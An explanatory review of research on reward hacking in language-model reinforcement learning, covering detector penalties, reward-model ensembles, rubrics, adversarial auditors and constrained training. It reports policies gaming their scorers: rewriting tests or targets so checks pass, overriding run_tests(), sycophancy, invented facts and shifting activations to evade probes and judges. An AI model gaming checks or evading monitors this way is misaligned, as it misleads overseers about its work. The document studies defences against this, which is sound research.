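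Without penalties, individual habits came to dominate the policy's outputs. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a rule against such openings took effect. In creative writing, almost every story from the unpenalised policy came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59 per cent of the reasoning traces for stories named the internet forum that the prompts came from, up from 1 per cent.

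Most of the rules concerned subtler faults. The counselling rules covered faults such as asking several questions at once, lecturing patients about how a technique works and crediting them with insights they hadn't expressed. The writing rules covered faults such as having a villain convert to the hero's view within a single scene. Over 90 per cent of the unpenalised policy's counselling replies broke at least one rule. Its replies broke more than four rules on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

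Baldo and colleagues also used the list of rules to test an alternative to penalties, repairing the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred response broke no rules and the rejected one broke at least one, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, and policies trained against it still improved at first and then declined on MindEval. Dynalize found mostly different faults the second time, although stacked questions appeared in both lists. Retraining on known exploits therefore didn't prevent new ones, and it may not have removed all the old ones.

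Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of half a point corresponds to a 62 per cent chance that a judge prefers the response, so one broken rule cancels only a mild preference of the reward model. This may be why the most common faults never disappeared and their rules stayed in the buffer to the end. Another possible reason is that the judge missed some of these faults. Baldo and colleagues report no error rates for the judge, so we can't put numbers into the deterrence inequality.

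The method can penalise an exploit only once it is visible in the rollouts. If 2 per cent of rollouts contain an exploit, a sample of 32 has about a 13 per cent chance of including it in at least two groups, and if 10 per cent contain it, the chance is about 84 per cent. The policy has therefore usually begun to learn a habit before the method penalises it. This delay matters little for "Okay", but it would matter more for an exploit that did damage the first time.

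The size of the benefit is uncertain for several reasons. GLM 5.2, the model that proposed the rules, also served as the MindEval judge, although two other judges found similar or larger gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points. About half of the improvement came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure, much the same things as the rules. The other four criteria improved by an average of 0.29 points. The main counselling comparison used one training run of each kind. The judge reads only the reply and the conversation, so a well-written summary of a report the model had not read would probably pass.

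### A penalty with a near-perfect detector

Some tasks make hacks easy to identify, which helps researchers separate the effect of a penalty from the errors of its detector. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The policy receives two files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the answer.

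The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer reaches the original target using each of the original numbers exactly once. A rollout is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. For example, one model was asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Another model rewrote the test so that any answer would pass.

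Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained it directly on the game. But after they first trained it on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2 per cent of which were hacks, reinforcement learning raised its hack rate to 96 per cent.

They then repeated the training with a penalty p, so that a real solution earned 1, a failed test earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − p. Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought the hack rate below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better. This is slightly surprising, because even with the largest penalty a hack earned 0.25, which is more than a failed test earned.

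GRPO's group average may explain this. Suppose that one rollout in a group of eight is a hack and p is 0.75. If four of the other seven solve the problem, the average is 0.53 and the hack has an advantage of −0.28. If none of the seven solves it, the average is 0.03 and the hack has an advantage of +0.22. The penalty therefore discourages hacking on problems that the policy can sometimes solve, but training still encourages it on problems that the policy never solves.

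Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalty with three other remedies:

- **Warnings in the prompt.** Telling the policy not to change the test suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did. But a strict warning drove the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 0.40.
- **Inoculation prompting.** The prompt told the policy to use the loophole during training, and the researchers removed this instruction afterwards. Hacking almost disappeared once the instruction was gone, but the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.
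- **Data filtering.** Removing the hacks from the worked examples before any training kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true reward of all, about 0.78.

With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving. Filtering the examples worked even better, and it requires checking each example only once, whereas a penalty requires checking every rollout. But filtering works only when the hacking comes from the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, so filtering would not have helped.

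The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the game. Khalifa and colleagues gave the policy programming problems with some tests visible and others hidden, and used a monitoring model to identify solutions that copied the visible answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on the HumanEval benchmark and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCode problems. The training had penalised changes to the game's files, not copied answers, so the policy seems to have learned something broader than leaving those files alone. The HumanEval share was still well above the same model's 0.03 before any of this training.

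The penalty formula uses the true reward to identify hacks, which developers usually can't do. Khalifa and colleagues point out that comparing the files before and after would be enough to detect hacks in the game, because every hack requires an edit. A file comparison would not reveal an invented finding in a summary.

### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

Wong and colleagues studied less reliable detectors. They built three tasks in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to hack without any encouragement. In the coding task, a program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for being valid code. The prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the program. If the model writes its own function with that name, that function replaces the real tests. With no penalty, all ten training runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

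To study accuracy in isolation, Wong and colleagues took the correct labels and flipped some at random. The detector then made mistakes, but in no pattern that the policy could learn. The penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for passing the tests. The table gives the expected reward for hacking, and for an honest attempt by a policy that solves 35 per cent of problems. The figures in the 90 per cent row come from the paper, and those in the other rows are calculated the same way.

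| Detector accuracy | Expected reward for a hack | Expected reward for an honest attempt | Solve rate at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | Above 0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | Above 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | Above 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | Never |

The last column shows that deterrence depends on the policy's ability as well as on the detector. A policy that rarely solves a problem without hacking loses little by hacking. Results from an easier set of problems support this. With no detector, only 60 per cent of runs on those problems ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A developer can therefore reduce gaming somewhat by choosing problems the policy can solve.

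*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier report on the coding task, describes a run in which the penalty was too small. The detector was 90 per cent accurate, so the average hack earned 0.8 points. An honest attempt that failed earned only 0.5, so training favoured the hack. A penalty of 4 points would have cut the average reward for a hack to −0.10, but it would also have punished honest attempts caught by false alarms more heavily. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced hacking to about zero, and the policy wrote better code than one trained without the loophole.

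Realistic detectors did worse than their accuracy suggested. Wong and colleagues tried a language model judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They set both to flag about 5 per cent of honest responses in validation data. Most training runs still ended in hacking, and the policies finished little better or slightly worse at programming than before training. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well or better, although they were no more accurate.

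A judge's mistakes depend on what a response looks like, so the kinds of hack it misses go unpunished and become more common. Over the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, lost between 30 and 34 per cent on the same responses, so replacing one judge with another may give little protection. Accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to choosing a detector. Four judges performed similarly on such a test, but the more capable ones held up better during training.

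A probe's training data also matters. The probe that failed had been trained on examples of other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe trained on examples of this particular hack was right only 80 per cent of the time during training, yet none of its three runs ended in hacking. One run in three did with a simulated detector that was 90 per cent accurate and made random errors. In the later, larger study, a probe trained on examples of the hack again suppressed it, but in new runs the policy's activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. These shifts could make the probe less useful as a detector afterwards.

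Raising the weight doesn't fully solve the problem. In the coding task, light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, and heavier ones suppressed it more often. But as the penalty came to dominate the reward, the policy's activations shifted further from what the probe could detect. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect answers that scored well with the probe. Raising w in the inequality can therefore lower d. Some methods adjust the weight during training, but they still depend on a detector that stays informative.

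An alternative to subtracting points is *screening*, in which training ignores any rollout that the detector flags. Screening puts less pressure on the policy to evade the detector, and with probes it prevented the shift in activations. It also does less harm when the detector is wrong. *Steering RL Training* found that, at the same detector accuracy, screened policies solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones. However, under screening the policy is not penalised for detected hacks and still earns the full reward for undetected ones, so undetected hacks could still spread. Screening failed more often than penalties did in that study.

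The medical task is closer to the problem of a learned reward model. Patients ask questions that suggest a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The policy earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. This imitates a scorer that rewards correctness but also wrongly gives some reward for flattery. Without a detector, the policy became more sycophantic, even though correct answers earned twice as many points.

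A simple probe penalty didn't reduce the sycophancy, and a simple judge penalty reduced it only partly. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that the detectors flagged more responses, replaced the hardest questions with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or switched the probe from penalties to screening. With these changes, sycophancy was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than in training without a detector, and matched the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points, and the judge version did not lower it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an earlier paper on the coding and medical tasks, also found that its best methods matched training without a loophole, but it warned that results varied between runs.

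The same changes gave uneven results in a third task, which rewarded short biographies for detail, accuracy and quality. The policy learned to add invented facts because the reward for extra detail outweighed the penalty for errors. An improved judge cut this by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the invented material in its training data, but only about 30 per cent of what the policy later invented.

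## Combining several scorers

A penalty acts only on exploits that its detector covers. A second scorer can stop an exploit from raising the reward even if nobody has noticed the exploit, as long as it doesn't also work on the second scorer. Some developers therefore score each response with several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine the scores into one reward.

### Four ways to merge scores

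The simplest rule takes the average of the scores. A stricter one takes the minimum. A compromise subtracts a measure of disagreement, such as the standard deviation, from the average. A *gate* gives the main scorer's reward only if the response passes a second scorer's check.

Suppose scorers A, B and C rate three responses to the same request. A gate sets the reward to A's score if B's score is at least 6, and to zero otherwise.

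| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Exploit of a flaw in A | 10, 5, 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Exploit of a flaw all three share | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 | 7 | 7.2 | 8 |

The answer that exploits scorer A beats the honest answer on the average, because A's error is large enough to outweigh the other two scores, but it loses under the other three rules. The answer that exploits the shared flaw wins under all four rules, and adding ten more scorers with the same flaw would not change that result.

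One scorer without the flaw could help a great deal. If it gave the shared exploit 3 and the honest answer 6, the honest answer would win under the minimum, but the average would still favour the exploit by 6.5 to 6. However, under the minimum, any one scorer's mistake can also make an honest answer lose. If C wrongly gave the honest answer 2, that answer would lose to the exploit of A.

All these rules except the average need scores with a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, so B might rate everything ten points lower than A does, and the minimum would then always be B's score. To fix this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

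### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they also flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

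The experiments first used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per request. When some labels were flipped, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores did not. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the typical single reward model by up to about 75 per cent with flipped labels and about 30 per cent without them. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

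The scorers' disagreement during training helps explain these results. With flipped labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20 per cent when the reward included a penalty on variance. The policy trained on the average apparently found responses that only some of the five scorers overrated.

This was a favourable test for ensembles. The same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the results, and the added label errors were random. The experiment did not include mistakes that human judges make consistently, which every reward model trained on their choices would learn.

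Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. The third task was writing factually consistent summaries. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, in groups of five that shared the same pretraining.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted the human choice between Reddit summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's picks.

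Ensembles of five reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. When best-of-n was used to choose Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's output 90 per cent of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

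Some habits appeared whichever reward model was used. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

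Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between merging rules, though the average usually did as well as any and the minimum was generally worse. Their results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, perhaps because strict rules such as the minimum mainly help against errors that the scorers don't share.

Pretraining several reward models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, including several scoring layers on one shared model, small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, and averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models. It cites a comparison in which the adapters resisted hacking better than the scoring layers. But the adapters and the averaging, at least as Eisenstein and colleagues describe them, save money by sharing pretraining, and those researchers found that their own ensembles benefited when the pretraining varied.

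### Why more scorers may add little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how much an ensemble gains from its size. If J scorers have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent scorers would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

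If the correlation ρ between scorers is 0.5, three scorers are worth 1.5 independent ones, five are worth 1.67 and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many scorers are combined, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 2 here.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of combined scorers. If one scorer is right 84 per cent of the time, five independent scorers of the same quality are right about 99 per cent of the time when combined. If the five have a correlation of 0.5, their combined accuracy is about 90 per cent, and adding more scorers with the same correlation cannot raise it above about 92 per cent.

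Real scorers seem to be strongly correlated. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four is equivalent to about 1.5 independent scorers. But they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes would look like errors the whole panel shared, so the true figure may be higher. They also cite Kohli's study, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among scorers can't reveal an error they all share. Raising a response's true quality by any amount and lowering every scorer's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Scores of 8, 8 and 7 could therefore belong to an excellent answer or to a poor one that all three scorers overrate. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

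*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the base model's responses, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward, but it can't remove an error that all of them make.

Afrin and Shihab also compared merging rules on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five judges chose among them. The average of the five picked a correct solution on 10 per cent of the problems, although one was available on about 37 per cent. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both reached 10.8 per cent, and the best single judge reached 7.5 per cent. The test was too small to separate any of these rules from the average. Overall, panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points.

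One possible way to make scorers' errors independent is to draw the scorers from different companies' models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on similar problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They asked a judge model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When a model acted as its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

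Rentschler and Roberts then added three judges from other model families and averaged the four rewards. Because the rewards were logarithms of probabilities, the average was fairly strict. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the averaged reward corresponds to a probability of 31 per cent, while a plain average of the probabilities would be 75 per cent. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found templates that most of the judges accepted.

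The researchers also returned to a single judge and gave it the true answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had 10 per cent of the answers and fell only slightly when it had 1 per cent. In this experiment, giving one judge the true answers to 1 per cent of the problems helped more than adding three judges.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a good response to a particular request. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. A criterion can also describe a fault, and the response earns that criterion's weight by avoiding the fault.

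A rubric can supply information that a preference model lacks, because its writer may know what a good answer contains. Suppose someone who has read the forty-page report writes a rubric for summaries of it, with 5 points for giving the sample size as 412, 3 for mentioning a limitation and 2 for describing the methods. A careful summary could earn all 10 points. A summary invented from the title would probably miss the sample size, but it could still earn 5 points with a vague remark about small samples and a plausible paragraph on methods.

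In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways rubric-based rewards fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training.

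To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers took the criteria that a policy had gained credit for since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise.

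The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, credited responses with claims they didn't make, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. A second judge like these would therefore miss many of the same exploits.

The stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omissions. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of requests. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

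Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9 per cent to correctness or the absence of faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts that belong in it. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. Still, judge models often favour longer answers, so a bias towards length can't easily explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones.

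They also found a sign of when to stop training that takes little compute to measure. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

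Other recent methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at each step and scores all the rollouts for a request on the rest, so the policy can rely less on a fixed template. But it can't supply a criterion missing from the original rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the original requirements but revises and reweights the criteria in response to the policy's errors, somewhat as evolving penalties do.

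### A scorer trained against an adversary

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a second scorer to recognise exploits of the first. Their *Auditor* is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. It runs on every rollout.

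The Auditor learns by competing with a *Hacker*, a language model trained to score highly with the reward model while avoiding detection. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus half the logarithm of the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. The Auditor trains on exploits from the Hacker and on genuine responses that human judges preferred and that also passed a task-specific check.

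Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with the formula

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the rejected response scores 2, the preferred one 4 and the Hacker's 7. Then G is 1.5. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2 and the response looks suspicious. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.15. Selecting on G alone worked nearly as well.

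After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is managing to fool it. It also revisits earlier exploits that it failed to catch. Beigi and colleagues then freeze it and train the actual policy on

gated reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where γ sets how severe the gate is. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, a genuine response at those averages keeps 79 per cent of its reward and an exploit keeps 4 per cent. The formula needs positive scores, however. It would turn an exploit's score of −4 into about −0.2, which is an improvement.

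The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees, and code gaming covers tricks such as hard-coding expected test outputs.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Average of several reward models | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
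| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved at first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than the ensemble on every measure, and the two other models tested showed the same pattern. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses gave part of the benefit, so both the examples and the gate matter.

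The reward model's activations seem to contain information that its final score loses. On the same high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine work an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, a smaller gap than the Auditor's, though the Auditor had the advantage of training on exploits of this kind. The Auditor may also be harder for a policy to evade than the probes that Wong and colleagues tested, because it reads the activations of a frozen reward model, which the policy can influence only through its text. Those probes read the policy's own activations, which training can shift.

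The reported accuracy is harder to interpret. Beigi and colleagues give error rates of 4 to 9 per cent, but also say that the Auditor ranks a genuine response above an exploit only 79 to 84 per cent of the time. Error rates that low would imply a correct ranking at least 85 per cent of the time, so the figures must come from different sets of responses. Accuracy also depends on the kind of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the length of summaries from 347 to 178 tokens, but was only slightly better than chance at recognising code gaming.

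Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data. If human judges had preferred the invented summary of the unread report, the summary could enter the Auditor's training as an example of genuine work. The task-specific check would then have to keep it out by comparing it with the report's forty pages.

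## Constraints whose weight adjusts during training

A developer who uses a fixed penalty has to choose its weight before training starts, but the weight needed to deter an exploit can change as the policy learns. The developer can instead set a limit on the unwanted behaviour, such as a hack rate of 10 per cent, and have the training procedure adjust the weight until the policy stays within that limit.

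### The constrained objective

In a constrained method, the developer asks for the policy that will

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ b

where E[ ] is an average over rollouts, r is the reward model's score, c is a second quantity called the *cost*, and b is the limit. The cost might be 1 for each rollout that a detector flags and 0 for the rest, which makes E[c] the measured hack rate. It might also be a graded score, such as another model's estimate of how harmful a response is.

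The usual way to train under such a limit is to fold it into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L = E[r] − μ × (E[c] − b)

The weight μ is called the *multiplier*. The policy's updates raise L, and a separate update changes the multiplier after each batch of rollouts:

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (E[c] − b))

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, the step size is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at zero.

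| Hack rate in the batch | Excess over the limit | Change in the multiplier | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The multiplier stays at 0.3 as long as the hack rate is 10 per cent. If the rate dropped to 4 per cent, the next update would lower the multiplier to 0.27.

The term μ × b is the same for every rollout, so it cancels out of the advantages. The policy in effect trains on r − μc, which applies an ordinary penalty whose weight μ changes during training. By trial and error, the procedure reaches roughly the weight that the developer would otherwise have to calculate from the deterrence inequality for penalties.

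Adjusting the weight doesn't improve the detector, however. If the detector catches only a fifth of hacks, a true hack rate of 50 per cent is measured as 10 per cent and the multiplier stops rising. If the policy then moves to hacks that the detector misses, the measured rate drops below the limit and the multiplier falls. A fixed penalty would at least keep its weight.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as a *shadow price* for harm, meaning the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth at the limit. It shows that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, average cost never rises as the multiplier grows. A developer can therefore find the multiplier by binary search on a small set of prompts, then use r − μc to choose among several sampled responses without changing the model's parameters.

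The derivation also gives the rate at which cost falls as the multiplier grows. This rate equals the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by the strength of the KL penalty. A larger multiplier therefore lowers cost only where responses to the same prompt differ in cost.

### A ceiling on the reward model's own score

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, introduced constraints as a remedy for overoptimisation. They proposed limiting the reward itself, by training the policy up to the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues had found and holding it there. They call the proxy score at that peak the *proxy point*.

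They studied a version of GPT-2 that wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. Its reward combined METEOR, which measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, with a score for whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety in place of human ratings.

To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one score at a time, with no KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation results against that score. Both curves rose and then fell. Because the two scores are correlated, raising one also changes the other, so they fitted a surface to the evaluation results over both scores together. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from those where the separate curves peaked, and no single run had reached that peak.

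They then compared several ways of using the proxy points:

- maximise the scores, with each proxy point as a ceiling
- stay as close as possible to the original model, with each proxy point as a floor
- stay as close as possible to the original model while each score equals its proxy point
- reach the proxy points, with no other aim

With a floor, the multiplier drops to zero once a score is high enough, and the score may then drift past its proxy point while training improves the other score. An exact target prevents this because its multiplier can turn negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

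Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the evaluation results. The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and automatic measures, and the method needs a trusted evaluation to locate the proxy points. A developer with such an evaluation could instead stop training when its score peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that stopping works badly with several scores, because each stops being useful at a different time. They offer a version that uses less compute by searching for the proxy points during a single run, with periodic checks against the trusted evaluation.

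Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the exact-target version, which they describe as the best of the original variants, in a more modern setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a single learned reward model and evaluated it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They located the proxy point in several runs and kept the most conservative value.

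A change made by Dai and colleagues shows how sensitive these methods are to the handling of the multiplier. The original method kept the multiplier between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near both ends. Dai and colleagues used large batches and therefore few updates, and found that the multiplier stayed high for too long. For example, if the input to tanh has climbed to 3 and the score then overshoots its target, three updates that each subtract 0.5 from the input would only lower the multiplier from 0.995 to 0.905, and training would still push the score up. They replaced tanh with clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1. Three updates of the same size would then take the multiplier from 1 to −0.5.

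With this change, the proxy score stayed near its target, but the gold score kept moving. Response lengths also varied more erratically than under any other method Dai and colleagues tested. They were promoting a rival method and had altered this one, so their comparison may be unfair to it. But the drift in the gold score points to a real weakness. Many policies of very different quality can earn the same proxy score, and a target for that score doesn't determine which of them training will produce.

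### A separate model of harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, constrains a learned cost instead of the reward. It trains one model on judgements of helpfulness and a second, the *cost model*, on judgements of harm. The policy maximises helpfulness while keeping its average cost under a set limit, and the multiplier adjusts as above. The cost model adds new information if it detects things that the helpfulness model misses.

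The limit is only meaningful if the cost model's scores are on an absolute scale. Scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have no fixed zero point, and Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that shifting the zero point can turn a policy that meets the limit into one that breaches it. A developer could avoid this problem by instead requiring the policy to improve on the reference policy by a set amount, but that is a different requirement, and a weak one if the reference policy was bad. A hack rate doesn't have this problem because zero hacks is a natural zero point.

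Safe RLHF adds "safe" and "unsafe" labels to the comparisons to fix the zero point of the cost scale. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses to a prompt give five labels but ten possible comparisons, and a comparison between two harmless responses still pushes one of them towards a higher cost. They construct a case in which five responses are enough for a harmless one to be scored as unsafe.

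Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one test, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response was that it couldn't be done without a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith. The cost model rated this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Their own cost model, trained on safe and unsafe labels alone, scored the same answer 0.05.

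### Oscillating multipliers

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit, so it tends to peak just as the policy gets back under the limit. The large penalty makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls until hacking gains more reward than the penalty removes, and the cycle repeats.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which one player tries to raise the product of two sets of numbers and the other tries to lower it. In the smallest version, each player controls one number and the solution is zero for both. If each player changes their number by half the other's current number at every step, the pair circles the solution and drifts outwards, from a distance of 1 to about 3 after ten steps.

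The average position over many steps can still approach the solution, and standard guarantees for these methods concern that average. This doesn't help developers much, since they deploy the last version of the policy. Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging a large model's parameters over all of training isn't a practical substitute. A KL penalty gives the policy's side of the problem a more favourable shape than it has in this game, but Li and colleagues note that the last version can still fail to settle.

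Their remedy is to take each step twice. The algorithm first predicts the next policy and multiplier. It then goes back and takes the real step, updating the policy against the predicted multiplier and the multiplier against the predicted policy. In the two-number game with the same step size, the pair is about 0.13 from the solution after ten steps.

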